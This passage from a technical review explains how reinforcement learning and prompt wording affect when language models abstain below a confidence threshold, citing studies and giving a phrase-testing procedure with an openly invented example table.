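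He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a likely reason for some of these failures. In the method Wu and colleagues used, the model writes several responses to each question. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose half of the responses abstain and half are wrong:

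| Threshold | Score for abstaining | Score for a wrong answer | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −9 | +4.5 and −4.5 | +1 and −1 |

After the division, the stricter threshold no longer strengthens the incentive to abstain, except in the rare groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, where some of the difference between thresholds remains. The division could also explain the sharp drop in coverage in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, because it makes a 0.1-point advantage for abstaining count as much as a full-point advantage. It may not explain Mohamadi and colleagues' weak result, since they used a method without the division for at least their logic puzzles.

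He and colleagues removed the division. Without it, questions with strict thresholds can dominate training, because the penalty grows from 1 at a threshold of 0.5 to 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. They therefore multiplied all the scores for a question by (1−t)ᵇ, which doesn't change when answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, and gradually raised b from 0 to 1 during training.

This training produced a single model that abstains clearly more often when its prompt gives a higher threshold. Across eight sets of questions, a 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, while the share of its answers that were right rose from 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics, abstention rose fairly smoothly as the threshold increased in steps of 0.01, including from 0.90 to 0.95, which is above the range used in training.

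The model still misses its targets, since 81% is well below 90%. It does worst on short factual questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9, the accuracy of its answers fell 38 percentage points short of the threshold, out of a possible 45. A model with ordinary training fell 39 short. The threshold-trained model lost only half as many points in the scoring because it abstained more, but it would have scored higher by never answering.

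Training a model to decide whether to abstain also has no clear advantage over training it to state its confidence and applying an external rule. He et al. found that training the decision gave a better overall score in a 30-billion-parameter model (0.26 against 0.24), while training the confidence gave a better one in a 4-billion-parameter model (0.24 against 0.21). But the stated confidence came only in steps of 0.1, so an external rule would give the same result for thresholds of 0.82 and 0.88.

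Terven and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with thresholds in the prompt and found no consistent gain, but they used only 504 questions, compared with He and colleagues' 30,000.

He and colleagues used only one prompt wording, which asks the model to answer only if its confidence is at least a given number. They don't report whether the model still follows the threshold when the prompt also asks for brevity or replaces the number with "slightly unsure".

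### Choosing a phrase by testing it

Developers who can't train the model or put a program between it and the reader have to rely on instructions. The following procedure is an inference from the experiments on prompts, thresholds and calibration, and no published study has tested it as a whole.

1. Choose a target probability. If a wrong answer costs L times as much as a right answer gains, the target is L/(1+L). For L = 4, it is 0.8.
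2. Collect several hundred questions with known answers, on the same subjects and in the same format as the real ones. Set half of them aside.
3. On the other half, estimate the effective thresholds of several phrases, such as "unsure", "even slightly unsure" and "not almost certain", with the curve-fitting method from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Keep the rest of the prompt identical, including the offer of "I don't know".
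4. Give each phrase 1 point for every right answer and −L for every wrong one. Take the phrase with the best score and check it on the questions set aside.

These invented results for 300 questions show how the last two steps work when L is 4:

| Abstain if … | Effective threshold | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsure | 0.55 | 168 | 42 | 0 |
| even slightly unsure | 0.78 | 132 | 18 | 60 |
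| not almost certain | 0.93 | 56 | 4 | 40 |

"Even slightly unsure" is closest to the target of 0.8 and has the best score. If each stricter phrase only removes answers, the differences between rows show why. Changing "unsure" to "even slightly unsure" removes 60 answers, of which 36 (60%) are right. That is below the 80% target, so the model shouldn't have given them. Changing "even slightly unsure" to "not almost certain" removes another 90, of which 76 (84%) are right. That is above the target, so the model should have kept them.

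A phrase can have an effective threshold near 0.8 and still score below zero. In that case, the model's confidence is probably a poor guide to which answers are right, and a different uncertainty word is unlikely to fix that. If "unsure" and "even slightly unsure" have the same effective threshold, the model isn't responding to the difference in wording. The check in step 4 matters because the best of several phrases will usually look somewhat better than it is.

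Developers need to test the phrase again when they change the model, the format or the subject, because the same sentence can have very different effects on different models and questions, as "truly don't know" did. Even a request for shorter replies can undo most of the caution, as it did in Moon's trained model, so developers should at least rerun the labelled questions with the current phrase after editing any part of the prompt.
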